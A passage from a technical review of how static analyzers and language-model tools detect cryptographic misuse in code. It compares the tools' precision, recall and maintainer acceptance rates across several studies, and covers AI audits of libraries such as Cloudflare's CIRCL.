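A precision of 43% would still be useful, because a reviewer could find nearly all the misuses by checking 226 calls instead of 10,000. At 5% precision, many developers would probably stop reading the alerts.

The 5% precision figure is very uncertain because it is based on only three false alarms in 21 files. The 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate runs from about 3% to 36%, so precision could be between 2% and 21% if recall stays at 80.8%. The test also counted files, while the example counts calls. A file can contain several calls, so the false-alarm rate per call is probably lower than 14.3%. The safe files also aren't a random sample of safe code, since most came from projects that had just fixed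 a misuse.

Misuse isn't always rare. About a third of the Android certificate checks that Olaiya and Nadkarni collected had an empty body. If a third of calls were misuses, even the rates from the real projects would give a precision of about 74%. Anyone planning to use such a detector would have to estimate how common misuse is in their own code and test the detector on a much larger sample of safe calls.

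### Training a model on program slices

CryptoLLM also uses program analysis, in this case program slicing, to select the relevant code for a model to classify. The model, CodeT5, learns from labelled examples and is not given written rules. Baek and colleagues report an F1 of 89.8% on previously unseen, real Android apps, compared with at most 64.5% for CryptoGuard.

Part of CryptoLLM's lead comes from reliability. It handled every app within the 20 minutes of analysis that Baek and colleagues allowed, while the other tools failed on a significant proportion. Those failures would matter to a developer, but they don't show that CodeT5 classifies slices more accurately than CryptoGuard's rules do.

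CryptoLLM was less robust to disguised code. Its F1 fell to 74.9% when Baek and colleagues rewrote misuses to look different, then rose to 98.8% after retraining on additional examples. Retraining can evidently teach the model to recognize disguises, much as a maintainer can add a rule to a static analyzer, but it may have to be repeated when developers invent new ones.

### Models that write rules for an analyzer

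A model can also write rules in advance for an analyzer to apply when it scans programs. This takes less computation because the model analyzes each library function only once, and it also lets people inspect the rules. But models write many incorrect rules. *Generating API Parameter Security Rules with LLM for API Misuse Detection* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem with GPTAid, a tool for C libraries that tests each rule by running code.

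GPTAid gives GPT-3.5-turbo the source code of a library function and asks for rules about each parameter. The model then writes a small program that calls the function correctly, and changes the program to break one proposed rule. GPTAid runs the changed program with tools that detect memory errors. It keeps the rule if the program fails inside the library function and discards the rule if the program runs normally.

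For example, a model generated the rule that programs must never pass an empty (NULL) pointer to `free`, the standard C function for releasing memory. The rule is wrong because C defines `free(NULL)` as harmless. Running a program that breaks the rule exposes the mistake, because no error occurs.

The location of the error matters too. In one test, the changed program passed NULL to both a database function and `strlen`, which measures the length of a string. The program crashed in `strlen`, so the crash was not evidence for a rule about the database function. GPTAid reads the error trace to catch such cases.

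After testing, the model compares the correct and faulty programs to make each rule more specific. GPTAid then turns the rules into queries for CodeQL, GitHub's static analyzer, using templates that Liu and colleagues wrote by hand for five common patterns.

Liu and colleagues checked the rules for 200 functions from eight libraries. Only 12% of the 2,858 rules that GPT-3.5-turbo first proposed were correct. Running code raised the precision to 79%, and the comparison step raised it to 92%. GPT-4, given only the initial prompt, reached 21%, so testing the answers helped far more than switching to the stronger model. The filtering also discarded some correct rules, and the final set covered 71% of those the researchers had identified themselves.

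With rules for 431 functions, GPTAid found 210 previously unknown misuses in 47 applications, and developers confirmed 150 of them. Of the 210, 51 involved the OpenSSL cryptographic library. One of these was in the source code of the programming language PHP, which called OpenSSL to create an object for computing a hash and then used the object without checking whether the call had succeeded. If the call fails, PHP passes a NULL pointer to `EVP_DigestInit` and can crash. The example in OpenSSL's own documentation omitted the same check.

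About 77% of GPTAid's alerts were correct. Nearly half of the false alarms arose because the CodeQL queries analyzed one function at a time and so missed checks in other functions. Liu and colleagues traced none of the false alarms to a wrong rule.

However, GPTAid can't find most of the misuses that CryptoGuard looks for. A program that uses ECB or a hardcoded key runs without any error, so GPTAid would discard a correct rule against either. Most of the OpenSSL misuses it found could crash the program or leak memory, not expose encrypted data. Other tests could detect some of the misuses it misses. For example, encrypting two identical blocks and comparing the results would reveal ECB. A hardcoded key would be harder to detect by running code, since a given key produces the same output whether it was hardcoded or randomly generated.

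### Models that filter an analyzer's alerts

In a filter design, a static analyzer detects possible flaws and a language model decides which alerts to discard. *LLM-Driven SAST-Genius* (2025) reports that this reduced false alarms from the analyzer Semgrep from 225 to 20, across security flaws in general. The reduction is valuable only if the filter keeps the real findings, since discarding every alert would remove all 225 false alarms.

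Some published tests can't show whether a filter wrongly discards real bugs. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Deshapriya, Licorish and colleagues, 2026) points to a test of an earlier filter, LLM4FPM, on real projects. Human reviewers had confirmed that 43 warnings were false, and the filter correctly discarded 37 of them. The sample contained no confirmed real bugs that the filter could have wrongly discarded.

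Common benchmarks contain few false alerts about cryptography for a model to filter out. *ZeroFalse* (Iranmanesh et al., 2025) used models to judge CodeQL's alerts on the OWASP Benchmark. Of the alerts about weak cryptography, 293 were correct and 54 false. All 218 alerts about weak randomness were correct, so filtering could only make those results worse. In *QASecClaw* (2026), Semgrep's alerts about weak cryptography, hashing and randomness were all correct before filtering. The model's filtering gained nothing and lost a few real findings about weak cryptography and hashing. If the model times out or returns an unreadable answer, QASecClaw keeps the alerts, which is a sensible safeguard.

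Real projects produce many more alerts to filter out, such as those for the thousands of harmless uses of `java.util.Random` that Chen and colleagues found. There seems to be no large test of whether a model can remove such alerts without losing real misuses. In the study by Xia and colleagues, GPT-4 correctly dismissed 14 harmless random generators, which is encouraging but a small sample.

Deshapriya and colleagues also ran their own test of filtering, though not on cryptographic alerts, and the results were mixed. They gave three models from 2025 (o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B) 704 hand-labelled warnings about Java code from PMD and SonarQube, which mainly check code quality. The best F1 score ranged from 0.52 to 0.96 depending on the dataset. These scores measure how well the models recognized false warnings, so they aren't comparable with CRYPTBARA's.

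Many of the warnings concerned conventions, such as whether a method needs a comment or a number needs a name. Projects disagree about these conventions, and Deshapriya and colleagues had to write the standards into the prompts. Checking whether a program uses ECB is more objective, but judging whether a particular SHA-1 call is harmless may be open to similar disagreement.

Deshapriya and colleagues also tried asking a model five times and taking the majority answer, as CRYPTBARA does. They tested this on the two kinds of warning that had caused the most errors and found no significant improvement. A debate between several copies of the model didn't help either, and it reduced Gemini's accuracy on one kind of warning from 64% to 33%. With o4-mini, a single answer cost about 0.9 cents, five answers 4.6 cents and a debate 3.7 cents. Voting corrects errors that vary from one answer to the next,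 but not an error that the model repeats every time. Unlike the self-check that helped GPT-4, it doesn't make the model reconsider an answer. Cho and colleagues didn't report CRYPTBARA's accuracy with a single answer, so it is unclear whether its five votes are worth the cost.

Simpler machine-learning models often did better than the language models on the same datasets, but only the simpler models had been trained on labelled warnings from those datasets. The results are therefore weak evidence about which kind of model analyses code better. They do suggest that a company with a large collection of reviewed alerts could train its own inexpensive filter.

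### Filtering hardcoded secrets

Secret scanners search source code for keys, passwords and access tokens. They usually look for strings that match known formats or seem random, without tracing where a string goes. This produces false alarms that a human reader would recognize at once. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026) reports that one scanner raised ten alerts on 292,527 lines from four open-source projects, all of them false. Six were for a template for a database address in the documentation, three were for passwords in documentation examples, and one was for a list of characters allowed in web addresses. Two widely used scanners, Gitleaks and TruffleHog, raised at least six times as many alerts per line.

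*Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (Rahman, Wahab and colleagues, 2025) tested models as filters for such alerts. It used a public dataset of 97,479 possible secrets, found by matching 761 text patterns against code from 818 GitHub repositories. People had confirmed 15,084 of these as real. The models received each candidate with a 200-character window of code around it. The test set contained 1,500 real secrets and 1,500 other strings.

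GPT-4o reached an F1 of 84.3% without examples and 93.9% with a few in the prompt. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, scored 41% without examples and 79% with them. After fine-tuning on 24,000 labelled candidates, it scored 98.5%, with four false alarms and 37 misses.

Real secrets made up half the test set but only about 15% of the original candidates. Applying the models' error rates to the original mix gives these estimates:

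| Model | Recall | Precision in the test | Estimated precision on the original mix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 86.3% | 82.3% | 46% |
| GPT-4o, a few examples | 94.7% | 93.3% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 97.5% | 99.7% | 99% |

The fine-tuned model's advantage is much larger on the realistic mix, because it raised false alarms on only 0.3% of the harmless strings. It also ran on a single graphics card in about a fifth of a second per candidate, so a company could use it without sending its code to an outside provider. Its score may be somewhat inflated, because the training and test cases came from the same pool of repositories and identical strings appear in more than one place.

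A secret that matches none of the filter's text patterns never reaches the model. But the patterns also prevent some strange false positives. *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) reports that small open models, scanning whole files without an analyzer, mistook the standard Python constant `calendar.MONDAY` for a hardcoded secret. They also commonly flagged code that used dotenv, which loads secrets from a separate file to keep them out of the source.

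Test files are another source of false alarms. *Quantum-Safe Code Auditing* (2026) evaluates a tool that searches for cryptographic code with text patterns and then passes the results to a model. The tool's precision for hardcoded keys was zero in the labelled sample, because every match was a published test value in a test file. Such alerts are easy to exclude by file path, but excluding all test files would also hide any real key that a developer had pasted into one.

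A secret filter also has a narrower task than a detector of cryptographic misuse. Rahman and colleagues count it as a success that their model ignored a login function with the fixed credentials "user123" and "password", which lack the randomness of typical secrets. An attacker who reads the code could still log in with them. The same filter might discard `"defaultkey"` from the CryptoGuard example because it looks like an ordinary phrase. Program slicing would show that the program turns that phrase into an AES key.

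## Scans of real repositories and the maintainers' replies

Real repositories have no benchmark labels, so researchers who scan them check the alerts by hand and send some to the maintainers. They can learn things from the replies that labels can't show, such as whether the flagged code protects anything and whether anyone intends to fix it.

### GPT-4's scan of popular projects

Xia and colleagues scanned popular GitHub projects with the November 2023 version of GPT-4-turbo, using the guided prompt and the self-check. They started with the 200 most-starred Java repositories and 895 Python repositories that other researchers had used to test LICMA, a static analyzer for Python. They left out tutorials, hacking toolkits, experiments and projects that warn against production use, because their maintainers are typically indifferent to security.

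Of the 1,095 repositories, only 44 in Java and 89 in Python had relevant cryptographic code, so GPT-4 analyzed 175 files rather than whole projects.

GPT-4 reported 37 misuses in the Java files and 38 in the Python files. The researchers rejected one of the Java alerts and nine of the Python alerts as false, which implies a precision of 87%. They also removed alerts that matched error patterns from their benchmark study. It's unclear whether the ten rejected alerts include these. If they don't, GPT-4's precision before this filtering was lower.

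The remaining alerts went to the maintainers as private security advisories where the project allowed it, and as public issues otherwise. The replies break down as follows:

| Misuse | Java: reported | Java: accepted | Python: reported | Python: accepted | Python: rejected | No reply, both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broken algorithm | 10 | 7 | 12 | 9 | 2 | 4 |
| Outdated protocol version allowed | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
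| Weak settings, such as few iterations | 14 | 10 | 13 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Hardcoded credentials | 7 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Predictable random values | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 37 | 26 | 29 | 20 | 3 | 17 |

No Java maintainer rejected a report. The totals add up to 66 reports, but the paper's abstract mentions 63 misuses. The abstract may leave out the three reports that maintainers rejected. The Java total is also one too high if the researchers discarded one of the 37 alerts. These discrepancies are too small to affect the overall findings.

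Xia and colleagues give acceptance rates of 100% for Java (26 of 26 reports) and 87% for Python (20 of 23), but these rates exclude the 17 reports that nobody answered. With those included, maintainers accepted 70% of the Java reports and 69% of the Python reports. Maintainers may not reply because the report is wrong, they lack time or they never saw it. If they had answered all 17, the overall acceptance rate would have been between 70% and 95%.

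The researchers removed ten false alarms, and maintainers rejected three more. In seven of these 13, GPT-4 flagged an old algorithm that was acceptable for its purpose, such as SHA-1 in a padding scheme. Two others were in test environments. In another two, the program read its cryptographic settings from outside the file, and GPT-4 assumed they were insecure.

### Why accepted misuses stayed unfixed

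Maintainers had fixed six of the 46 accepted misuses and were working on another 23 when the study appeared. They left 11 unfixed for compatibility reasons and six because a secure version would be slower.

Compatibility is a serious obstacle to fixing cryptographic code because changing a setting can make existing data unreadable. A key derived from a password with 1,000 iterations differs from one derived with 600,000, so a program that only raises the number can no longer decrypt its old files. It has to record which setting each file used or convert all the old files. The maintainers of Apache Druid fixed a weakness in how the program generated keys, then reverted the fix at users' request.

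A popular commercial VPN used a non-random initialization vector. Its developers agreed that this was a flaw but put performance first. Generating a fresh random vector for every message takes time, and sending it usually adds bytes to the traffic.

Other misuses remained because the code had not kept up with changing standards. Elasticsearch's developers had dealt with an obsolete version of TLS in the search engine in 2019, but did not do the same for TLS 1.0 after the IETF deprecated it in March 2021. The maintainers of Twisted, a Python networking library, at first defended 1,024-bit DSA keys, but changed their minds when Xia and colleagues showed them the NIST guideline against such keys. Some of Twisted's settings followed OpenSSH, the most widely used SSH implementation, which still had outdated options itself.

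A language model may be able to flag such a deprecation before anyone adds it to an analyzer's rules, but only if its training data is recent enough.

### How CRYPTBARA's 172 alerts became 22 reports

Cho and colleagues ran CRYPTBARA, their combined detector for Python, on GitHub projects with more than 5,000 stars. It flagged 172 potential misuses in 34 repositories. The researchers reviewed the alerts by hand and reported the 22 they considered potentially exploitable.

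By August 2025, maintainers had patched four of the 22 reported alerts and were discussing 11. They judged the other seven low-risk and did not plan to patch them. The paper's abstract describes all 22 as confirmed by maintainers, which is generous for the 11 still under discussion. The 22 also aren't representative of all the alerts, because the researchers chose to report serious ones. The 150 unreported alerts could include many correct but minor findings, many false alarms or both, so precision can't be calculated from the scan.

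One of the four patches was in DB-GPT, a framework for building AI applications on top of databases. DB-GPT derived keys from passwords with 100,000 iterations, and the maintainers raised the number to 800,000. OWASP currently recommends at least 600,000 for the key-derivation function it uses. The old value satisfied CRYPTBARA's rule, which lists 100,000 as a safe example. The model may have relied on newer guidance from its training data, or it may have misapplied the rule. The alert was useful in either case, but a tool that followed the rule strictly would not have raised it.

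Another report concerned this code, shown here in condensed form:

```python
class LabelEncryptor:
    def __init__(self, user_id):
        key = hashlib.sha1(user_id.encode()).digest()[:16]
        self.iv = hashlib.sha256(key).digest()[:16]
        self.key = key

    def encrypt(self, msg):
        cipher = AES.new(self.key, AES.MODE_CBC, self.iv)
        return cipher.encrypt(pad(msg.encode()))
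```

Cho and colleagues describe the misuse as a repeated initialization vector. Each user always gets the same one, so encrypting the same message twice gives the same ciphertext. The maintainers acknowledged the problem but hadn't released a patch.

The key is a worse problem than the vector. The program computes the key only from the user ID, so anyone who knows the code and a user's ID can compute it too and decrypt that user's data. A random vector would hide repeated messages from other people but wouldn't stop this attack. A maintainer can therefore accept a correct report that omits the most serious flaw in the same few lines.

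### Replies to reports from static analyzers

Zhang and colleagues had earlier sent maintainers findings from five static analyzers, including CryptoGuard and CogniCrypt. They ran the tools on 200 popular Apache projects and manually checked the alerts in a sample of 15 projects for each tool. Of those alerts, 416 correctly identified a misuse under the tools' rules. The researchers chose 57 of the 416, with at most seven for each of twelve Java classes and interfaces, and filed each as a pull request.

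Maintainers responded positively to 17, rejected 30 and didn't answer ten. The replies depended heavily on the type of misuse:

| Subject of the report | Reports | Positive | Rejected | No reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ciphers and modes | 7 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Settings for password-based encryption | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Certificate checks and TLS | 13 | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| Hash functions | 7 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
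| Hardcoded keys and key store passwords | 11 | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| Random number generation | 7 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Other | 7 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

In 16 of the 30 rejections, the maintainers said the code had nothing to do with security. The database layer Apache Phoenix, for example, offers an SQL function named `MD5`, whose purpose is to compute MD5. Ten more rejections concerned test code or archived code that no longer ships. Some of the test code accepted every certificate so that tests could run without real ones.

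In the last four cases, the maintainers wanted to see an attack. When told that its RSA key was too short, one team replied that it was "unable to identify any security impact" and asked for a demonstration.

Only nine of the 17 positive replies led to accepted changes. For the other eight, the advice was incomplete, the repair was too complicated, or both. One tool's advice amounted to replacing "ECB" with "CBC" in the name of a cipher. CBC also needs an initialization vector, which the program has to create, store and supply again for decryption, so changing only the name can make the program crash. Replacing an empty certificate check is even harder, because the developers also have to obtain certificates and configure the machines that use them.

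A language model could help with this part of the job by writing the whole repair for the code it is given. Neither of the scans that used a language model tested whether a complete repair makes maintainers more likely to accept a change.

### Why the acceptance rates aren't comparable

Xia and colleagues write that their acceptance rates far exceed the 30% that static analyzers achieved in the earlier study. But the 30% is 17 of all 57 reports, including the unanswered ones, while their own rates exclude unanswered reports. The gap shrinks when both studies use the same denominator, and reverses for completed fixes:

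| Measure | GPT-4 | Static analyzers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted, as a share of replies | 46 of 49 (94%) | 17 of 47 (36%) |
| Accepted, as a share of all reports | 46 of 66 (70%) | 17 of 57 (30%) |
| Fixed by the time of the study | 6 of 66 (9%) | 9 of 57 (16%) |

The last row may slightly understate GPT-4's share because maintainers were still working on 23 of its findings. If they finished all 23, the share would rise to 44%.

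Much of the remaining gap could come from which alerts the researchers sent to maintainers. Zhang and colleagues deliberately spread their reports over many kinds of API, including hash functions and random numbers, where maintainers often see no security issue. About three quarters of GPT-4's reports concerned broken algorithms or weak settings, and maintainers accepted 69% of those. The static analyzers' reports on ciphers and password-based encryption did about as well, with nine positive replies out of 12. The categories don't match exactly, because GPT-4's reports on broken algorithms can include hash functions, and 12 reports is a small sample. Still, the comparison suggests that maintainers care more about the kind of misuse than the kind of tool that found it.

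Hardcoded credentials are an exception. Maintainers accepted six of GPT-4's seven reports on them and none of the static analyzers' 11. GPT-4 may have been better at recognizing keys that matter, or Xia and colleagues may have filtered out the ones that don't, since they reported only misuses they thought posed a real threat. Zhang and colleagues kept any alert that matched an accepted definition of misuse. A fair test would send maintainers alerts from GPT-4 and the static analyzers on the same projects, filtered the same way and without naming the tool.

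The researchers also approached maintainers differently, through either pull requests or advisories. A pull request is a request to change the code immediately, whereas maintainers can discuss an advisory in private and agree with it without committing to anything. In the Twisted case, a researcher turned a rejection into an acceptance by persisting and citing a good reference.

### Four static analyzers on 328 Go projects

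Static analyzers can scan far more code than any of these teams could discuss with maintainers. Andersson and Monperrus ran CodeQL, Gopher, Gosec and Snyk Code on 328 Go projects with a median size of about 59,000 lines, and the tools raised 7,473 alerts. The researchers call these alerts misuses, but nobody knows how many are real, because the researchers had no list of correct answers and could check only small samples.

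The alerts fell on 6,152 distinct lines of code, only 1.3% of which were flagged by all four tools. For 92.6% of the lines Gosec flagged, no other tool raised an alert. CodeQL was much more selective, and 81.7% of its findings matched those of at least one other tool.

The 1.3% figure overstates the disagreement between the tools, partly because their rules differ. CodeQL has no rules for insecure algorithms, so it could not have raised any of the 2,341 alerts in that category. The tools also report the same problem on different lines. Gosec flags the line that imports the MD5 library, while Snyk Code flags the line that uses it, and a comparison by line number counts these as two findings.

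All four tools look for faulty TLS settings, which allows a fairer comparison. They flagged 1,391 lines for such settings and agreed on 80, or 5.8%. CodeQL raised only 210 TLS alerts, so all four could have agreed on at most 210 lines.

Andersson and Monperrus checked five TLS alerts from each of several groups. Of the five that only Gosec raised, three were false alarms on properly configured connections, and two flagged code that was insecure only if a developer turned on a risky option. All five that only Snyk Code raised were correct, though three flagged code that was insecure on purpose. The five that all four tools raised were also correct. Each flagged code that turned off Go's standard certificate check, but one program replaced it with its own check, which could be safe.

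The results for SSH were similar. An SSH client should check the server's key before connecting, or an attacker can impersonate the server. Three tools look for programs that skip this check, and the five sampled alerts they agreed on were all correct. Of five alerts that only Gosec raised, one was correct, one was in a test file and three were on harmless code. CodeQL found some cases the other tools missed, where a developer had written a custom check that accepted every key.

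This is reasonable evidence that an alert deserves more attention when several tools raise it, but weak evidence of how much more, because even if all five alerts in a random sample are correct, the 95% confidence interval for the group's precision extends down to about 48%. An alert that only one tool raises may also be that tool's most valuable finding, as with CodeQL's custom SSH checks.

Andersson and Monperrus didn't send the alerts to maintainers, so their study has no acceptance rate to compare with the others. The rate would probably have been low, because the tools did not distinguish MD5 in a signature from MD5 in a checksum, and Apache's maintainers usually rejected alerts about uses like checksums.

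### Why a scan can't measure recall

A second tool can be a poor check on recall when there is no list of the misuses in a project. Xia and colleagues took 40 of the misuses that maintainers had recognized and ran CryptoGuard on the Java cases and LICMA on the Python ones. The static analyzers found only 15% of them.

GPT-4 found misuses that the static analyzers missed, but this doesn't show that it had higher recall. The list contains only misuses that GPT-4 found, so GPT-4 scores 100% on it by construction. LICMA is also a weak baseline because it has only six rules.

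A fairer comparison would also run in the other direction. Suppose the static analyzers find n real misuses in the same files, and GPT-4 also finds m of them. If the two kinds of detector miss things independently, then:

GPT-4's recall ≈ m / n

The 15% corresponds to m = 6. GPT-4's recall would be about 75% if the static analyzers had found eight real misuses in total, and about 20% if they had found 30. The study doesn't report this total, n, and even with it the estimate would probably be too high, because detectors tend to find the same easy cases and miss the same hard ones.

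Researchers who select files by their use of cryptographic libraries also miss home-made ciphers in files that import no such library. The model never receives those files, so the resulting count excludes the ciphers.

### From an accepted report to a working attack

When a maintainer accepts a report, it usually means that the code departs from good practice, which is a much weaker claim than that someone can break in. For example, raising DB-GPT's iteration count from 100,000 to 800,000 makes each password guess take eight times as much computation, which is worth doing. But an attacker would first have to obtain the encrypted data. Even then, the higher count would not protect a very weak password, and a long random one would have been safe at the old count.

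A demonstrated attack is better evidence, and some Apache maintainers had asked for one. *Chai* (Villa, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which AI agents look for cryptographic misuse and try to build a working attack for each case. The researchers tested it with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and the open model Kimi K2.6, all much newer than the models in the other scans.

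Chai looks for misunderstandings between a library and the programs that use it. A typical case involves JSON Web Tokens, signed messages that websites use to recognize logged-in users. The standard allows a token to carry the public key for checking its own signature, and in 2018 the library node-jose accepted such keys by default. An attacker could exploit that in a few steps:

1. Create a new pair of keys, one private and one public.
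2. Write a token that names an administrator as the user, and sign it with the private key.
3. Put the public key in the token and send it to the website.

The library checks the signature against the key in the token and correctly reports a match. If the website treats a match as proof that it issued the token, it logs the attacker in as an administrator. The website's code may look fine to a reviewer because it never mentions keys inside tokens.

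Chai looks for such cases by sending the same certificate or token to many libraries and noting where they disagree. Some disagreements expose bugs in the libraries. In others, each library's behavior is defensible, but a program may be relying on a check that its library doesn't make. Chai then searches a database of dependencies, built from 50,000 important open-source repositories, for programs that use the library. An agent reads each program to answer one question, such as whether it trusts a key supplied in the token. If the program looks vulnerable, the agent tries to attack a running copy on an isolated virtual machine.

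This avoids the difficulty that the models in the earlier tests had with code outside the file. The agent also doesn't have to study the library again for every program that depends on it.

Some attacks only show that an internal function misbehaves when a test calls it directly, without showing whether an outsider could reach that function. The system tries to turn these into attacks on the complete application. It then tries to restore as many of the application's default settings as possible, because an attack that needs an unusual configuration may affect nobody.

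Villa and colleagues report more than 100 vulnerabilities and security bugs, most of them in applications. The application findings were still under investigation when the paper appeared in June 2026, so it's too early to know how many the maintainers will accept. The work also doesn't update the GPT-4 scan, because Chai needs two libraries that respond differently to the same message, and a program that uses ECB or a hardcoded key doesn't produce such a difference. No published scan seems to have looked for those ordinary misuses with a 2026 model and followed up the results with maintainers.

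People still review every report before it goes out, so that maintainers don't waste time on false ones. Villa and colleagues estimate that this work takes two to five hours per disclosure, or 200 to 500 hours for 100 findings. That's why they report the most severe flaws first, and flaws in libraries before those in individual applications.

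## Audits of cryptographic libraries by recent models

A bug in a cryptographic library can affect every program that uses it. CryptoGuard's rules are little help in finding such bugs because they cover calls to a library, not its code. Library developers rely instead on test vectors (inputs with known correct outputs) and fuzzing, which runs the code on huge numbers of generated inputs. Both can miss errors that depend on unusual values. A language model can also compare the code with what the algorithm is supposed to do.

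### CryptoScope

*CRYPTOSCOPE* (Li, Ji and colleagues, August 2025) presents a tool that gives a model reference material to compare code against. The model first summarizes the code, including its parameter sizes and algebra. If the code implements one of 42 common algorithms, the model checks it against a reference document based on US federal standards. For other code, the model follows worked examples that turn security goals such as confidentiality into specific checks.

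CryptoScope then uses the summary and this first analysis to search a knowledge base of more than 12,000 entries from books, research abstracts, Stack Exchange answers, expert blogs and write-ups of hacking competitions. The model reads the closest matches before giving its final verdict. If the code defines an elliptic curve, the tool also sends the curve's parameters to the mathematics program SageMath to test for known weaknesses.

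The researchers tested CryptoScope on 92 samples of flawed code in 11 programming languages. About 57% came from published vulnerabilities and 30% from competition challenges, and the researchers wrote the rest to violate cryptographic standards. The main measure was a "credibility" score for the relevance, informativeness and logic of each answer:

| Model | Alone | With CryptoScope | Gain in points |
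| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.73 | 90.11 | 9.38 |
| Qwen-Plus | 72.39 | 75.76 | 3.37 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.74 | 79.07 | 13.33 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 64.92 | 71.34 | 6.42 |
| GLM-4-Flash | 53.93 | 69.40 | 15.47 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 53.34 | 59.51 | 6.17 |

The paper's abstract gives larger gains, such as 28.69% for GLM-4-Flash, because it reports them relative to the model's original score. Retrieval accounted for most of GLM-4-Flash's improvement, since the model's score fell to 56.16 without the knowledge base. Removing the preliminary analysis lowered DeepSeek-V3's score more than removing the knowledge base did. A plausible reason is that the stronger model already contained much of the information in the entries.

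The credibility score of 80.73 comes from another language model, which compared answers with human-written reports, so it isn't the percentage of flaws found. The judge may give higher scores to answers that sound expert, and CryptoScope supplies its models with expert text to draw on. The judge could also make the same error as the model it grades, just as models in the earlier tests made the same errors about `KeyGenerator`. Li and colleagues report no comparison of the judge's scores with human ones.

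One of the four measures, cosine similarity, doesn't require a judge. It compares the meaning of two texts numerically, and it rose for every model, by 0.7 to 6.7 points. But a report that a check is missing can score as very similar to a report that the check is present.

All 92 samples in the benchmark contain a flaw, so the scores don't measure how often CryptoScope would flag sound code. This is a more extreme form of the problem with MASC. Some of the competition write-ups in the knowledge base may also describe challenges from the benchmark, and the paper doesn't mention removing them.

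Li and colleagues also ran CryptoScope with DeepSeek-V3 on 20 open-source projects and listed nine flaws. Several are ordinary misuses, such as ECB mode and a low iteration count. The most serious is probably in fastecdsa, a Python library for elliptic-curve signatures. An ECDSA signature consists of two numbers, r and s, and the verifier must reject it unless both lie between 1 and n − 1, where n is a constant set by the curve. The C code in `_ecdsa.c` lacked this check, which could let an attacker bypass signature verification.

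Two other findings concern modulo bias, which makes some characters in a random string more likely than others. Suppose a program picks one of 62 letters and digits by taking a random byte modulo 62. A byte has 256 possible values, and 256 = 4 × 62 + 8, so eight characters correspond to five byte values each and the other 54 to four. The bias makes a password slightly easier to guess, but it's far less serious than accepting a forged signature. Li and colleagues don't report what the maintainers thought of any of the nine findings.

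### Seven bugs in Cloudflare's CIRCL

The security firm zkSecurity used much newer models to audit CIRCL, Cloudflare's experimental library of advanced and post-quantum cryptography. *AI meets Cryptography 1* (Chaliasos and Pham, July 2026) describes the results. The firm ran models with a simple prompt and also with "skills", instructions written by its experts. It later ran zkao, its own audit agent, on projects where the models had already found real vulnerabilities.

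Seven bugs were worth reporting, and Cloudflare has fixed all of them. Opus 4.6 with skills found five, GPT-5.3 with skills found one, and zkao found one. Chaliasos and Pham also checked that zkao's current version consistently finds all seven. They credit none of the seven to the simple prompt but don't say in the post which ones that prompt missed, so the value of the experts' instructions is unclear.

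| Bug | AI's severity | Cloudflare's severity | Found by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold RSA computes powers in floating point | Critical | Low | Opus 4.6 |
| The prover can set the security level of an equality proof | High | Low | Opus 4.6 |
| An equality proof confuses positive and negative numbers | High | Low | Opus 4.6 |
| A combined BLS signature can cover repeated messages | Medium | High | Opus 4.6 |
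| HPKE encryption skips checks on pre-shared keys | Medium | Medium | GPT-5.3 |
| Threshold RSA computes weights in 64-bit integers | High | Medium | Opus 4.6 |
| Attribute-based encryption splits a secret wrongly | Critical | Critical | zkao |

The last bug, in CIRCL's attribute-based encryption, broke access control completely. In this kind of encryption, a policy such as "doctor AND cardiology" determines who can decrypt a file. The library enforces an AND by splitting a secret so that a reader needs the pieces for both attributes, and the splitting code had a one-line mistake.

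Human experts validated each finding, checked whether an attacker could exploit it, and handled the disclosure. Someone else had already reported the HPKE bug to Cloudflare, so only six of the seven findings were new to the company.

### A power too large for its number format

The first bug in the table is in CIRCL's code for threshold signing, which divides a private key among several players so that a set number of them must cooperate to sign. The function `Deal()` creates the shares with a polynomial:

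f(x) = a_0 + a_1·x + a_2·x² + … + a_{t−1}·x^{t−1}

Here a_0 is the secret, the other coefficients are random and t is the number of players needed. Player number x receives f(x) as a share. Any t correct shares are enough to recover the secret, while fewer reveal nothing about it. CIRCL stored the coefficients as integers of unlimited size, but it computed the powers of x like this:

```go
xi := int64(math.Pow(float64(x), float64(i)))
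```

A `float64` has 53 significant binary digits, so it can represent every whole number up to 2^53, about 9 × 10^15, but only some larger ones. For example, 3^34 is 16,677,181,699,666,569, and the closest values a `float64` can store are one lower and one higher. `Deal()` multiplies the power by a coefficient that can be hundreds of digits long, so an error of one in the power makes the share wrong by the entire coefficient.

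With 100 players and a threshold of 27, the share for player 100 requires computing 100^26, or 10^52. That is about 10^36 times the limit for exact whole numbers.

The conversion to `int64` causes a second problem, because that type can't hold a number above about 9.2 × 10^18. Chaliasos and Pham give 20^16 as a smaller case that fails. A `float64` can store this number exactly, because it equals 5^16 times a power of two, but the number is about 6.6 × 10^20, roughly 70 times the `int64` maximum. Avoiding floating point would not be enough, because the powers need integers of unlimited size, as the coefficients do.

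Because of the bug, players either can't produce a signature or hold shares that don't reconstruct the intended key. Small tests wouldn't reveal this, because with five players and a threshold of three, the largest power is 5², or 25, which both formats store correctly.

A static analyzer could easily flag floating-point arithmetic in a cryptographic library, but even that rule would need exceptions. In a Hacker News discussion of the audit, one commenter pointed out that the signature algorithm Falcon uses floating-point numbers by design.

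### Severity ratings depend on callers the model can't see

The AI and Cloudflare agreed on the severity of two of the seven bugs. The AI rated four higher than Cloudflare did and one lower. Cloudflare rated the threshold RSA bug low because it considered the problem unlikely to arise, while the AI rated it critical because the function produced incorrect key shares.

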